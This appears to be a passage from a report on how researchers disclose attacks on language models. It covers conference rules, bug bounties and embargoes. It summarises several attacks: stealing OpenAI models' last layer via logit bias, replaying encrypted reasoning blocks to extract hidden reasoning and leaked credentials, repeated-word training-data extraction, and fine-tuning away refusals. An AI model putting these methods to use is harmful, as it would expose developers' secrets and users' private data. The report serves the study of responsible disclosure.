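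The team got OpenAI's permission before attacking its models, and OpenAI confirmed the results. At OpenAI's request, the researchers did not publish the sizes of the GPT-3.5 models or extract their last layers. The table shows how many queries the attack needs. The final column is based on the team's estimate that the attack needs about ten times as many queries when users cannot combine logit bias with visible probabilities.

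| OpenAI model | Finding the number of internal numbers | Recovering the last layer | Last layer at ten times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 | $40 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 | $120 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | $20,000 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | $80,000 |

The dates come from the team's announcement, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The researchers had found the basic method in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial models. They built a working version in November and notified the companies in December, with a 90-day embargo. Google restricted its interface after the 90 days, and OpenAI restricted its own on 3 March 2024. The team published later that month.

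Both companies limited the use of logit bias together with visible probabilities. As the last column shows, this made the attack more expensive but not impossible, and $20,000 is not much for a rival company. The strongest variant that needs no visible probabilities took 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25. Removing logit bias altogether would have prevented the attack, but customers use it for legitimate purposes, such as restricting a model's answers to a fixed set of options. As a compromise, Carlini and colleagues suggested letting users ban certain tokens but not adjust their scores. They also suggested adding random numbers to the last step of the calculation, so that the model looks wider than it is.

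A classifier can wrongly flag harmless requests, while a change to the interface takes a feature away from everyone who relied on it. The interface change affects fewer people, but they can't get around it by rewording a request.

Delaying disclosure much longer would probably not have kept the flaw secret. Carlini and colleagues report that Finlayson and colleagues independently discovered it at about the same time.

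### Hidden reasoning in 2026

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show users at most a summary, partly because competitors could train their own models on the full text, a practice known as distillation. Their interfaces also return an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the user's software sends back with the next request so that the company does not have to store it.

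In May 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green found that these encrypted blocks could be used outside the conversation they came from. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (Green, 2026) describes putting a block from one account into a conversation on another, where OpenAI's model could still use its contents. Green tried to get models to reveal the full hidden text and mostly failed, but still reported the flaw through the OpenAI and Anthropic bug bounties. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce the result. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning to its documentation.

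Green took these replies as permission to publish and hoped someone else would take the idea further. In the post, Green also advised the companies to prevent blocks from being reused across conversations or accounts, since it is better to start "patching holes before you see the water coming through them".

A larger group took up the idea within weeks. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) gave encrypted reasoning from a strong model to a weaker, cheaper model from the same company. The companies had trained their best models to refuse to reveal their reasoning, but it was easier to get the weaker models to copy it out. This worked on models from all three companies. The recovered text was close to the length the companies had billed for, which suggests that the copies were nearly complete.

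The flaw also affected ordinary users. Programmers often post logs of their sessions with AI agents online, including encrypted blocks that they cannot read. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 such blocks from 6,708 public sessions and found 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys, and 367 pieces of personal information. Some of these secrets appeared nowhere in the visible part of the log, so even a user who carefully cleaned it up could have leaked them.

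The group reported its findings to the three companies, Microsoft and Hugging Face before publishing. Its disclosure statement does not say when, but the tests took place in early July and Green linked to the published paper on 11 August, so the companies probably had less than six weeks' notice. All of them acknowledged the report, and the attacks then stopped working on their interfaces. In a companion article, Panfilov and colleagues say the main fix was to tie each block to the conversation and the model that produced it.

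The May warning and the July report concerned the same design, but only the July report led to a quick repair. Green could show that the blocks were reusable but not that anyone could do much harm with them, whereas Panfilov and colleagues presented decoded passwords. This difference in response gives researchers a reason to develop an attack further before reporting it, which delays the report and makes the resulting paper more dangerous. Green's publication also gave others the starting point for the stronger attack while the flaw was still unfixed.

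Even the quick repair had a gap. Companies often sell access to their models through other firms' cloud services, which have their own interfaces. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, released in September, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that the same attack still worked on Anthropic and OpenAI models through Microsoft's Azure service. More than 99% of the recovered texts had the expected length. They told all three firms before submitting the paper, but Azure was still unpatched at the time of writing. Microsoft had also received the earlier report.

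An attacker may not need the encrypted blocks. Javaheri and colleagues gave a weak model the visible summaries and answers, and had it write plausible reasoning to fill the gaps. They then compared this substitute with real reasoning, using open models whose full reasoning they could see. After two rounds of training, a small model trained on the full reasoning averaged 32.3% across three sets of maths problems, while one trained on the substitute averaged 31.0%. The experiment was small, but it suggests that closing the replay flaw protects passwords in old logs better than it protects companies from distillation. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) explores another route, in which the user switches off the built-in reasoning and gives the model a tool to reason in instead.

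### Retraining without the data

A developer can permanently remove memorised text by training a new model on data that does not include it. This is the only one of these repairs that deals with the cause of data extraction, but for a large model it can take months and cost far more than any of the attacks described here. A developer is therefore more likely to make the change in its next model than to replace the current one, and a 90-day embargo would usually end well before then.

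Retraining removes information from the model without blocking any requests. Losing a stranger's phone number hardly matters. Removing dangerous knowledge to prevent jailbreaks matters more, because much of that knowledge also appears in textbooks that students and doctors need. The removal may also be incomplete. If a developer deletes every copy of a novel from the training data, reviews and essays may still contain long quotations from it, which the model can memorise.

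### Copies that nobody can recall

These repairs do not affect copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Pattern filters and classifiers usually run alongside the model on the developer's servers, and anyone running a private copy can leave them out. Restricting the interface does not help, because the owner of a copy can read every internal number directly. Refusal training and retraining produce a new version, but the old file keeps working, and people who want to misuse it have no reason to update.

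Refusal training is also easy to undo in a private copy. When Nasr and colleagues tried their fine-tuning attack on the chat version of Meta's Llama 2, the share of outputs containing memorised text rose from zero to 3.7%. With a hosted model, the developer could at least have inspected the fine-tuning examples or suspended the attacker's account.

The team shared its results with the makers of all the open models it studied. An early warning can help them improve their next release and help companies that host the current one add filters. It does not protect the copies already in circulation, however long the embargo lasts.

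### Do disclosed attacks keep working?

OpenAI's patch stopped the original repeated-word attack on ChatGPT, but similar behaviour appeared in Google's Gemini models. Google released these models after the attack became public, and many of the researchers behind the attack worked at Google DeepMind. Even so, Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of Nasr and colleagues' 3,750 attempts. It leaked much less than ChatGPT had. Only 0.35% of the text it produced after diverging was memorised, and the team spent $113 to recover passages from 23 documents. In *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025), researchers triggered divergence in Gemini 2.5 Flash but not in GPT-5-mini, and did not try to extract training data.

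Memorisation itself has clearly outlived the patch, as Ahmed and colleagues showed with their book extractions two years later.

In these cases, the company that received a report often stopped the exact attack, but the same weakness could still be exploited in a different way, in another company's product or through another host. These are individual cases, and researchers are more likely to publish an old attack that still works than one that has stopped working. To estimate fairly how long attacks keep working, someone would have to rerun a fixed set of them on every new model.

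### Can a developer fix a reported jailbreak?

People disagree about whether developers can fix jailbreaks. Pessimists think full mitigation may be infeasible. Peng and colleagues start from this position, noting that no defence has yet made a model invulnerable. They point to image recognition, where a decade of research and thousands of papers on similar attacks brought only "limited progress". A company that agrees may see little point in inviting reports of single jailbreaks, since it expects there will always be another.

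On the optimistic view, a developer can usually stop a reported jailbreak. The experiments with retrained classifiers support this, and it is compatible with the pessimistic view because developers can often patch an exploit even when they cannot remove the vulnerability. The practical disagreement is about how much a patch helps, which depends on how much effort attackers need to find a variant that works. A report that leads to a classifier update helps a lot if most attackers only copy published prompts, and less if they can adapt them.

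The harm model for software embargoes can give a rough estimate of the harm at stake. It assumes that open attack after publication causes 5 units of harm a day, so ten days without a fix cause 50 units. Suppose the flaw is a jailbreak, the developer retrains its classifier during the embargo, and all the attackers switch to altered versions after publication. If harm falls in proportion to the success rate that Peng and colleagues measured, 6.4% of it remains, which is 0.32 units a day, or about 117 units over a year.

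The embargo still prevents the 50 units of harm that publishing ten days before the update would cause. But the update fails to prevent more than twice that much harm, and delaying publication another month would only postpone it. The developer can reduce this remaining harm by retraining the classifier whenever a new variant appears. The researcher can reduce it by publishing the finding without the working prompt, unless attackers can easily work out the prompt from the description.

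## Conference deadlines, preprints and academic credit

Academics who find a flaw usually want to publish it at a conference. In computer science, conferences carry much of the prestige that journals have in other fields, and many accept submissions for peer review only once or twice a year. A doctoral student needs a few accepted papers to graduate and find a job. A student who misses a deadline can be delayed by several months, during which another team may publish the same flaw and get the credit.

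Security conferences give researchers little time to finish their work after the submission deadline. At IEEE S&P, a leading symposium, reviewers consider only what was submitted by the deadline and any extra material they request. The equally prominent USENIX Security Symposium gives authors three more days to upload code and data, then allows no changes. A team attacking a live chatbot therefore has to finish its experiments before the deadline and while the attack still works.

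Researchers have a reason to notify the developer late, because they may be left with incomplete results if the developer blocks the attack halfway through their experiments. This reason is strongest when the developer fixes flaws quickly.

High scientific standards can lengthen the wait, since testing a jailbreak on five models takes longer than testing it on one. In its *Call for Papers*, ACM CCS, another of the main security conferences, sensibly asks authors who attack machine-learning systems how general their attack is, for example whether it works on several families of models. It also sensibly rejects mere collections of "trial-and-error probes".

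Researchers can protect their results and still tell the developer about a vulnerability. They can save dated outputs, record the model version and ask the developer to confirm the finding, as Carlini and colleagues did with OpenAI for *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Carlini's team notified OpenAI months before the company restricted its interface, and the paper still did very well at a conference.

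Academic credit can also encourage early reporting. *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research* (Koch, Hartung et al., 2026) cites earlier work showing that reviewers treat vulnerability identifiers, such as CVE numbers, as a sign of important research. Researchers have to report a flaw to get a CVE number. This incentive is weaker for jailbreaks, because flaws in hosted models rarely receive CVE numbers.

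### What the conferences require

IEEE S&P has the firmest disclosure rule of the four leading security conferences. For the 2027 conference, authors must tell the vendor about a vulnerability by the rebuttal deadline, when they answer the reviewers' questions. The organisers strongly recommend doing so before submission, and authors who haven't done so must explain why and describe their plans for disclosure. Reviewers can reject a paper over a missing disclosure. The chairs allow longer delays only in exceptional cases.

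The other three are less specific. NDSS, the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, expects authors to address disclosure when a flaw could have a high impact. CCS and USENIX treat disclosure as part of research ethics in general.

| Conference | Must authors tell the vendor? | By when? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE S&P 2027 | Yes, apart from exceptional cases | The rebuttal deadline, preferably before submission | Reviewers, and an ethics committee if they flag the paper |
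| NDSS 2027 | They should report a high-impact flaw or at least discuss a plan | No fixed date | Reviewers, and an ethics board if they flag the paper |
| CCS 2026 | Not explicitly, but a paper on real-world vulnerabilities needs an ethics section | No fixed date | Organisers can reject a paper that lacks the section |
| USENIX Security 2027 | Not explicitly, and an ethics appendix is optional | No fixed date | Reviewers assess the ethics of every paper and may ask for more information |

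Conference ethics rules have moved in different directions. Koch and colleagues compared the policies of ten security and privacy conferences from 2018 to 2026. CCS had only a general sentence on ethics until 2025, then introduced a required ethics section. USENIX asked authors in 2026 to analyse how their research affects everyone with a stake in it, but made the ethics appendix optional for 2027. CCS still refers authors to the 2026 USENIX policy for guidance.

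*Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) recommended that authors give their timeline for disclosure, or explain why disclosure would do more harm than good. It also recommended giving vendors enough time to repair a flaw before publication. IEEE S&P sets a date, but bases it on the reviewing schedule, not on how long a repair takes.

The 2027 rule can let a team wait months before telling a developer about a vulnerability, as applying it to the 2026 timetable shows. IEEE S&P's *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026* gives 13 November 2025 as the second submission deadline. *2026 47th IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy*, a conference listing, gives 17 February 2026 as the deadline for rebuttals and 17 April for final versions. Suppose a team finds a jailbreak on 1 September 2025 and tells the developer on the last permitted day, 17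 February. The developer then hears about it 169 days after the discovery and 96 days after the submission deadline. If the fix takes 60 days, it arrives on 18 April, a day after the final version is due.

By then the flaw has been open for 229 days. In the harm model for software embargoes, where attackers have a 0.1% chance of finding a secret flaw each day, it does 24.3 units of harm before publication. Reporting it on the day of discovery would have limited the harm to 1.8 units. With the delay, the flaw stays open less than four times as long but does almost 14 times as much harm, because attackers have more chances to find it and more time to use it.

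The big machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) have a different tradition of disclosure. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) described research on attacking AI models as following a "zero notification paradigm", in which authors published without warning anyone. This was less reckless than it sounds, because many of the papers attacked general algorithms or other academics' experimental defences, which had no vendor and no users.

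Some researchers gave advance notice anyway. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) broke the defences in 13 papers. Its team told all the papers' authors before publishing, and authors from 12 of the papers replied and confirmed the results.

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR now have general ethics policies, but it is not clear that any of them sets a deadline for telling a developer about a vulnerability. Researchers who publish there have often borrowed the 90-day embargo from software security instead.

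### Peer review as an accidental embargo

Confidential review keeps a paper secret for months, whether or not anyone has decided that the flaw it describes should be kept secret. Authors in the first round of USENIX Security 2027 submitted their papers by 25 August 2026 and were due to hear the result on 3 December, 100 days later. Accepted papers go online after 14 January 2027. Second-round papers are due on 26 January, and those accepted are published 197 days later on 11 August, the first day of the symposium. First-round authors can ask USENIX to hold their papers until that day, 351 days after their submission deadline.

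A rejection lengthens the wait. A team could submit a paper to NDSS on 19 August 2026, receive a rejection on 4 November, send it to USENIX in January and publish it in August 2027. If the team says nothing until a conference accepts the paper, the public doesn't learn of the flaw for almost a year.

Unlike a real embargo, peer review gives the developer no chance to work on a fix, because reviewers must keep the paper confidential. The IEEE S&P committee for 2027 includes people from Google DeepMind and Microsoft Research. If one of them reviewed a paper on a flaw that the authors had not yet reported, they could not simply warn their employer's security team.

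Confidential papers can also leak. In January 2026, ACM CCS (2026) announced that intruders had downloaded about 500 files from HotCRP, its submission website. Other security conferences use the same software. There is no indication that any of these files described an unreported AI flaw, but if one did, outsiders may have learned of the flaw before the developer. Researchers can avoid this by telling the developer before they submit.

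ICLR has long posted anonymous submissions on OpenReview, a public website, while reviewers are still assessing them, whereas NeurIPS and ICML have normally kept papers private until they accept them. Submitting an attack to ICLR therefore amounts to disclosing it publicly. A team that wants a 90-day embargo has to notify the developer about three months before submissions appear, so the open process encourages earlier notice than a confidential one.

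### Preprints and the fear of being scooped

A preprint is a version of a paper that its authors post online without waiting for peer review. Its date lets them show that they had a result before a rival did. IEEE S&P, USENIX and NDSS permit preprints during review, though NDSS discourages them.

The same conferences try to limit publicity so that reviewers don't learn who wrote a paper. IEEE S&P and NDSS ask authors not to advertise their results widely. This restriction matters more for an agent exploit than for a jailbreak, because users need to know about the exploit to protect themselves. IEEE S&P invites authors with special circumstances to ask for an exception. USENIX explicitly lets authors disclose flaws to the public during review, but warns them against timing publicity in a way that reveals their identity.

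An embargo prevents researchers from using a preprint to establish that they made a discovery first. A team that has promised a developer 90 days of silence cannot post its paper during that time, while a less careful team with the same discovery can publish at once. Researchers who notify developers therefore have the most reason to fear being scooped.

The fear that someone else will publish first has some basis. The researchers who found the repeated-word attack on ChatGPT told OpenAI about it 50 days later. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* reports that several other people found the same odd behaviour during that time, and at least one of them posted about it on Twitter. They missed the more important part of the discovery, which was that the text came from the model's training data. Anyone who had made that connection could have published it before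 OpenAI received a report.

*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) estimated the size of gpt-3.5-turbo using the same mathematical property of model outputs as the attack by Carlini and colleagues on the last layer of OpenAI's models. Finlayson and colleagues collected their data between 1 and 19 February 2024, after OpenAI had received the report from Carlini and colleagues but before it restricted its interface. Both papers came out in March. If Finlayson and colleagues had worked a month faster, they could have made the method public before the fix.

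The coincidence also undid part of the agreement with OpenAI, which bound only one of the two teams. Carlini and colleagues had withheld the sizes of the GPT-3.5 models, but Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo. From nearly 6,000 outputs, they estimated that the model had at most about 4,650 internal values, and suggested 4,096 as the likely figure because designers tend to choose powers of two.

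The two teams also disagreed about what they had found. Carlini and colleagues treated the method as an attack and warned the companies. Finlayson and colleagues preferred to see it as a useful feature, since customers could use it to check whether a company had secretly changed its model. They concluded that the benefits outweighed the harm to the companies and that the interfaces did not need to change, so they had little reason to observe an embargo.

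The two teams made the same discovery, and neither seems to have lost much credit as a result. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* was selected for an oral presentation at ICML, and the other paper appeared at COLM, a conference on language models. The dates of these and two other studies follow.

| Study | Discovery | Developer told | First public version | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
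| Repeated-word attack (Nasr and colleagues) | 11 July 2023 | 30 August 2023 | 28 November 2023 | Conference version in 2025 |
| Last-layer attack (Carlini and colleagues) | Idea in 2020, practical use in October 2023 | December 2023 | March 2024 | ICML 2024 |
| Size of gpt-3.5-turbo (Finlayson and colleagues) | Data from February 2024 | – | March 2024 | COLM 2024 |
| Book extraction (Ahmed and colleagues) | August 2025 | 9 September 2025 | January 2026 | – |

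In the three cases with a known notification date, the researchers told the developer within about three months of finding a practical attack, then waited roughly another three months or more before publishing, following the 90-day custom. Nothing in the dates suggests that they delayed a report to meet a conference deadline. Checking submission deadlines would not show whether they did, because there is no public record of rejected papers and only the researchers know which conference they first planned to submit to.

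Four papers are enough to show that early notice is compatible with academic success, but not how common early notice is. Researchers who gave early notice are probably the most willing to publish an exact timeline, since a team that delayed its report for a deadline has no reason to reveal the delay. Several researchers also worked on more than one of the four papers, so the papers are not fully independent examples.

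### How many papers report telling the vendor?

The largest count covers security research as a whole. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, examined all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences in 2024 and found that 257, or 22%, mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities. Many of the other 78% proposed new designs or proved theorems and had no specific flaw to report to vendors.

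Koch and colleagues came closer to measuring a disclosure rate by selecting papers that looked for actual flaws. Of 23 security papers published between 2018 and 2025, 16 reported telling everyone responsible, one reported telling some of them, and six reported no disclosure. Two of the six gave a reason. In one case the flaws were already fixed in the latest software, and in the other they were in blockchain programs whose owners were anonymous. Among 19 papers on privacy violations, only four reported full disclosure.

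The security figure is 70%, but it comes from only 23 papers. Even if they had been a simple random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about half to 84%. The figure still suggests that custom is stronger than the written rules, since most of the ten conferences had no explicit disclosure requirement for most of the period. That custom may not extend to AI research. The privacy papers came from many of the same conferences, yet most of their authors reported telling nobody.

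No published count seems to cover attacks on AI models alone. A count would also need to examine what the disclosure statements contain. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of jailbreaks over long conversations, has a section headed "Responsible Disclosure", in which the author explains that no vendor received advance notice because the techniques were already widely known. The author withheld the exact prompts instead. A search for "responsible disclosure" would group this paper with one whose authors waited 90 days to publish.

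*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) has a more detailed disclosure statement. Its authors wrote to Anthropic in April 2026 and reported the attack to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 20 May. They wrote in the paper that they were not releasing their findings "for now", to give the companies time, but the paper went online in September with that sentence still in it. They probably wrote the statement while the work was confidential and never updated it, so even a detailed disclosure statement may not describe what happened.

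Neither Sri Ramulu and colleagues nor Koch and colleagues recorded when preprints appeared, so their data cannot show whether attack papers cluster around conference deadlines. Researchers could test this by comparing the posting dates of attack papers with those of other AI papers. The comparison is needed because deadlines increase the number of papers on every subject.

### Would developers act without publication?

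The pressure to publish also has a benefit, because it gives researchers a reason to search for flaws that nobody pays them to find and to keep going when a company ignores them. The researchers who wrote the cipher paper received no meaningful feedback from Anthropic's user-safety address, so they e-mailed individual researchers whose addresses they found on the company's papers. Someone without a paper to publish might well have given up after the first message.

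Companies can be slow to recognise a type of flaw that academics already know about. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), researchers published the first model-stealing attack in 2016, but no AI vendor explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. If the researchers had waited for a vendor to accept such reports before publishing, the public might not have learned about model stealing until 2023.

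The delay is also evidence against relying on publication alone. If a published paper were enough to make companies act, their policies should have changed much sooner than 2023. But policies are only a rough guide to whether companies acted, because a company can fix a flaw without listing it in its disclosure rules.

Companies seem to respond better to a specific attack with a publication date. Google and OpenAI both acted around the end of the embargo on the last-layer attack, and companies repaired the encrypted-reasoning flaw only after researchers had decoded real passwords. The demonstrations may have mattered more than the prospect of a paper, but these cases don't show which did. Academic credit encourages both, since a paper needs a convincing demonstration and a publication date.

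Academic credit gives researchers little reason to check old flaws. Conferences favor new results, so a new way to extract information from a model can earn a publication. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, for example, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used 20 token probabilities from a single request to work out the numerical precision of OpenAI and Google models. Rerunning a published jailbreak on this year's models would show the public whether the developers had fixed it, but it earns much less recognition. USENIX has stopped accepting replication papers for its 2027 symposium.

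## Bug bounties, prizes and non-disclosure agreements

In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Two years later, OpenAI was offering $50,000 for one kind of jailbreak, but only to people who signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep their findings secret. Bounties can therefore lead people to report a flaw sooner while keeping the details from the public indefinitely.

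### How payment affects timing

Many bounties pay only the first finder. Anthropic, for example, pays for the first report of a software flaw, provided its staff can fully reproduce it. Suppose a bounty pays $20,000 for a flaw, and there is a 1% chance each day that someone else will report it. A researcher who waits 30 days has a 26% chance of losing the money, so the expected reward falls to about $14,800. Such a bounty gives researchers a reason to report immediately, even though another month of experiments would often earn them more academic credit.

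Bonuses for thorough reports weaken that incentive. If a polished report earned 20% more, the same researcher could spend up to 18 days polishing it before the risk of someone else reporting first outweighed the bonus. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, avoids this problem in its *Client Bug Bounty Program* by setting the reward after the finder has discussed the flaw with its developers. Finders can earn more by improving their test cases after they submit. This rule would suit jailbreaks, which take weeks to test properly. A student could report one transcript on the first day and send the other 199 later.

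According to its *Bug Bounty Program FAQ*, Mozilla usually pays nothing to finders who publish first if its developers have to drop other work for an urgent fix.

Rules about new products also affect timing. Anthropic treats products in beta as "non-core" for the first month after their release. If non-core flaws earn less, someone who finds one in the first week may earn more by waiting three weeks to report it. OpenAI, by contrast, plans short campaigns that pay extra for testing newly launched features, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. When it raised its rewards in November 2026, OpenAI also promised to top up bounties from the previous 30 days. Without top-ups, anyone who expects rewards to rise has a reason to delay reporting.

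Bounties that open for only a month or two bunch reports together. People rush to finish before the window closes, and anyone who finds a jailbreak the day after may save it for the next bounty. That wait can be short. One of Anthropic's bounties closed on 18 May 2025, and a successor opened four days later. But on 11 September 2026 Mozilla paused its bounty for flaws in its websites until early 2027, according to its *Web and Services Bug Bounty Program*. Mozilla still accepts reports of critical flaws, but anyone who found a less serious one that week would have to wait more than three months to submit it for payment.

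### What 264 AI companies accept

Piao, Li and Woods, in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They took the companies from lists by the market researcher Gartner, then searched bounty platforms, the web and the companies' own sites for reporting channels. They also used archived pages to trace how the policies changed up to August 2025.

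The study found no channel for security reports, not even an e-mail address, at 96 companies (36%). Another 40% ran bounties, 16% had unpaid disclosure programmes and the rest gave only a contact. The policies of 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws or AI products.

Those that did were much readier to accept some flaws than others.

| Type of flaw | Policies that mention it | Policies that accept it |
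|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 9 |
| Model stealing | 10 | 9 |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 |
| Hallucination (made-up answers) | 7 | 1 |

Companies most wanted to hear about attacks that threaten their customers' data or their own intellectual property. Their most common reason for excluding an AI flaw was a lack of demonstrable impact, which eight companies gave. Seven said the model was behaving as expected, five said the problem could not be reproduced reliably, and four said the risk was low. Only two said they could not patch the flaw. One of them, OpenAI, argued that model flaws "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

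Google excluded jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session. This is a weak reason if the user is asking for help with a weapon. Google's other reason, that full mitigation may be infeasible, is better, but reports can still be useful without it.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with AI incident records and academic papers, and found that the policies generally came later. The earliest mention of AI in any policy dates from December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. The incident records go back to 2012, and in 2006 researchers were already asking whether machine learning could be secure. The gap was smaller for language models. Asana, which makes project-management software, invited reports of prompt injection in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT.

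Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. This comparison probably exaggerates the mismatch, because incident records rely heavily on the news media, which are more likely to cover an offensive chatbot than a stolen model.

A company may accept reports of AI flaws even if its policy doesn't mention them. The company behind Cursor, a coding tool, patched a prompt-injection flaw although its policy did not mention AI. The figures are therefore better evidence of what researchers can find out before reporting than of how companies handle reports. A policy that doesn't mention AI can still delay a report, because the researcher has to look for a contact and guess whether the company will want the report.

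### Safe harbour

A safe harbour reduces the legal risk of reporting. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and in 18% of the others. Anthropic promises not to sue people who follow the rules of its software bounty in good faith, but reserves the right to decide who has done so. Mozilla's *Security Bug Bounty Program* goes further by treating research within its rules as authorised under the main American anti-hacking law and waiving any conflicting terms of service.

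People who test jailbreaks often have less protection. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to get harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and that a safe harbour may not apply when a company excludes jailbreaks from its security programme. Reporting a jailbreak also lets the company identify which account to close, so a researcher who fears losing access has a reason to finish every experiment before contacting anyone.

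The rules of a safe harbour can also limit when a researcher publishes. Anthropic says it fully supports the right to publish software flaws, but asks researchers not to tell anyone about a flaw until it gives written permission. It also forbids threats to disclose a flaw irresponsibly. It is unclear whether a polite note that the details will appear in 90 days would count as a threat, but publishing on that date without Anthropic's permission would break the rules. The company has closed its separate unpaid programme for software flaws, so these terms now apply to new reports of such flaws.

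### Where a researcher can send a jailbreak

OpenAI pays its largest jailbreak reward for getting past its safeguards against biological weapons. In July 2026 it turned a temporary contest into an ongoing private bounty and doubled the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). To win, a participant needs a universal jailbreak that defeats a set biosafety challenge. OpenAI may pay smaller amounts for partial success, at its discretion. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign an NDA that covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

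Anthropic's equivalent covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced rewards of up to $25,000 for invited researchers who could break a classifier system Anthropic had not yet released. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a rule that participants may not disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent.

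In both cases the company decides whether an attack qualifies, and the standard can be strict. In an earlier test, Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail. An attack that succeeded on nine would have been alarming but would not have counted. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that researchers cannot see the grading rules of the current bounties, and that a company has an incentive to play down a successful attack on its own product.

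Anthropic announced its more open, unpaid programme for hacking jailbreaks as the US government lifted restrictions on Claude Fable 5, Quartz (2026) reports.

Anthropic has also published a draft scale for grading these jailbreaks. It adds up scores for four things: how much the jailbreak helps an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers can get hold of it. The total places the jailbreak in one of five levels, from 0 to 4, which Anthropic can raise but not lower.

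Two of these scores depend on timing. A jailbreak gets full marks for availability if it is already public and none if a trusted person is keeping it confidential, so publication can raise its official severity. This makes sense as a measure of danger but is a problem if researchers use the rating as a credential. The other score can fall with time, because the scale compares a jailbreak with the tools attackers have on the day of the assessment. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a well-known flaw in widely used software. It would have been serious in December 2021, when the flaw was new, but would rate zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. A researcher who wants a high rating therefore has a reason to report early.

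| Where to report | Pay | When the finder can publish | Who grades it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biological-weapon bounty | Up to $50,000 | With OpenAI's consent | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's weapon bounty | Up to $25,000 (May 2025) | With Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's hacking programme | None | On a date agreed with Anthropic | Anthropic, using a public draft scale |

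Other large developers offer less. Google relies on feedback buttons inside its products, and has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons, they could flag a bad answer but not describe the method that produced it, and nobody acknowledged their report. SpaceXAI directs reports of model problems to the safety e-mail address that sent Barton-Cooper only an automatic reply. Meta's bounty focuses on conventional security problems, and the company has objected that some AI flaws cannot be reproduced consistently.

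Piao and colleagues counted more AI-related policy changes at Microsoft than at any other company. Most of them changed how Microsoft rates and pays for flaws. Microsoft also publishes a separate severity table for AI flaws, so a researcher can estimate the reward before deciding whether to report.

### OpenAI's $172,000 reward

OpenAI's November 2026 reward increase applies to its Security Bug Bounty, which covers flaws in its software. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT earns a base reward of up to $30,000, or $100,000 in exceptional cases, and bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. Pogorelec does not report that the increase covers jailbreaks.

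Most AI-specific problems belong in the Safety Bug Bounty, which OpenAI (2026) launched in March. Quinn reports a maximum reward of $7,500. The programme covers attacks that hijack an agent, provided they work at least half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*. It also covers answers that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning, as in the attacks on encrypted reasoning earlier in the year. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from this programme too, though ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* notes that the company periodically runs private campaigns for some of them.

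The two programmes overlap. Teams from both review the safety reports, and an agent exploit that gives an attacker access to someone else's account may count as a security flaw. A researcher who shows only that an agent can be made to misbehave may earn a few thousand dollars, but might earn many times that by showing that the exploit can obtain a stranger's files. This difference in pay adds to the incentive to develop an attack before reporting it.

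The software bounty can also bring more public credit. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers to technical security flaws that outsiders report in its products.

### Intermediaries

A researcher can also sell a jailbreak to a third party. 0DIN, a bounty programme run by Mozilla, pays for flaws in widely used models from any developer. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists $500 to $1,000 for an ordinary jailbreak and $15,000 for extracting a model's parameters.

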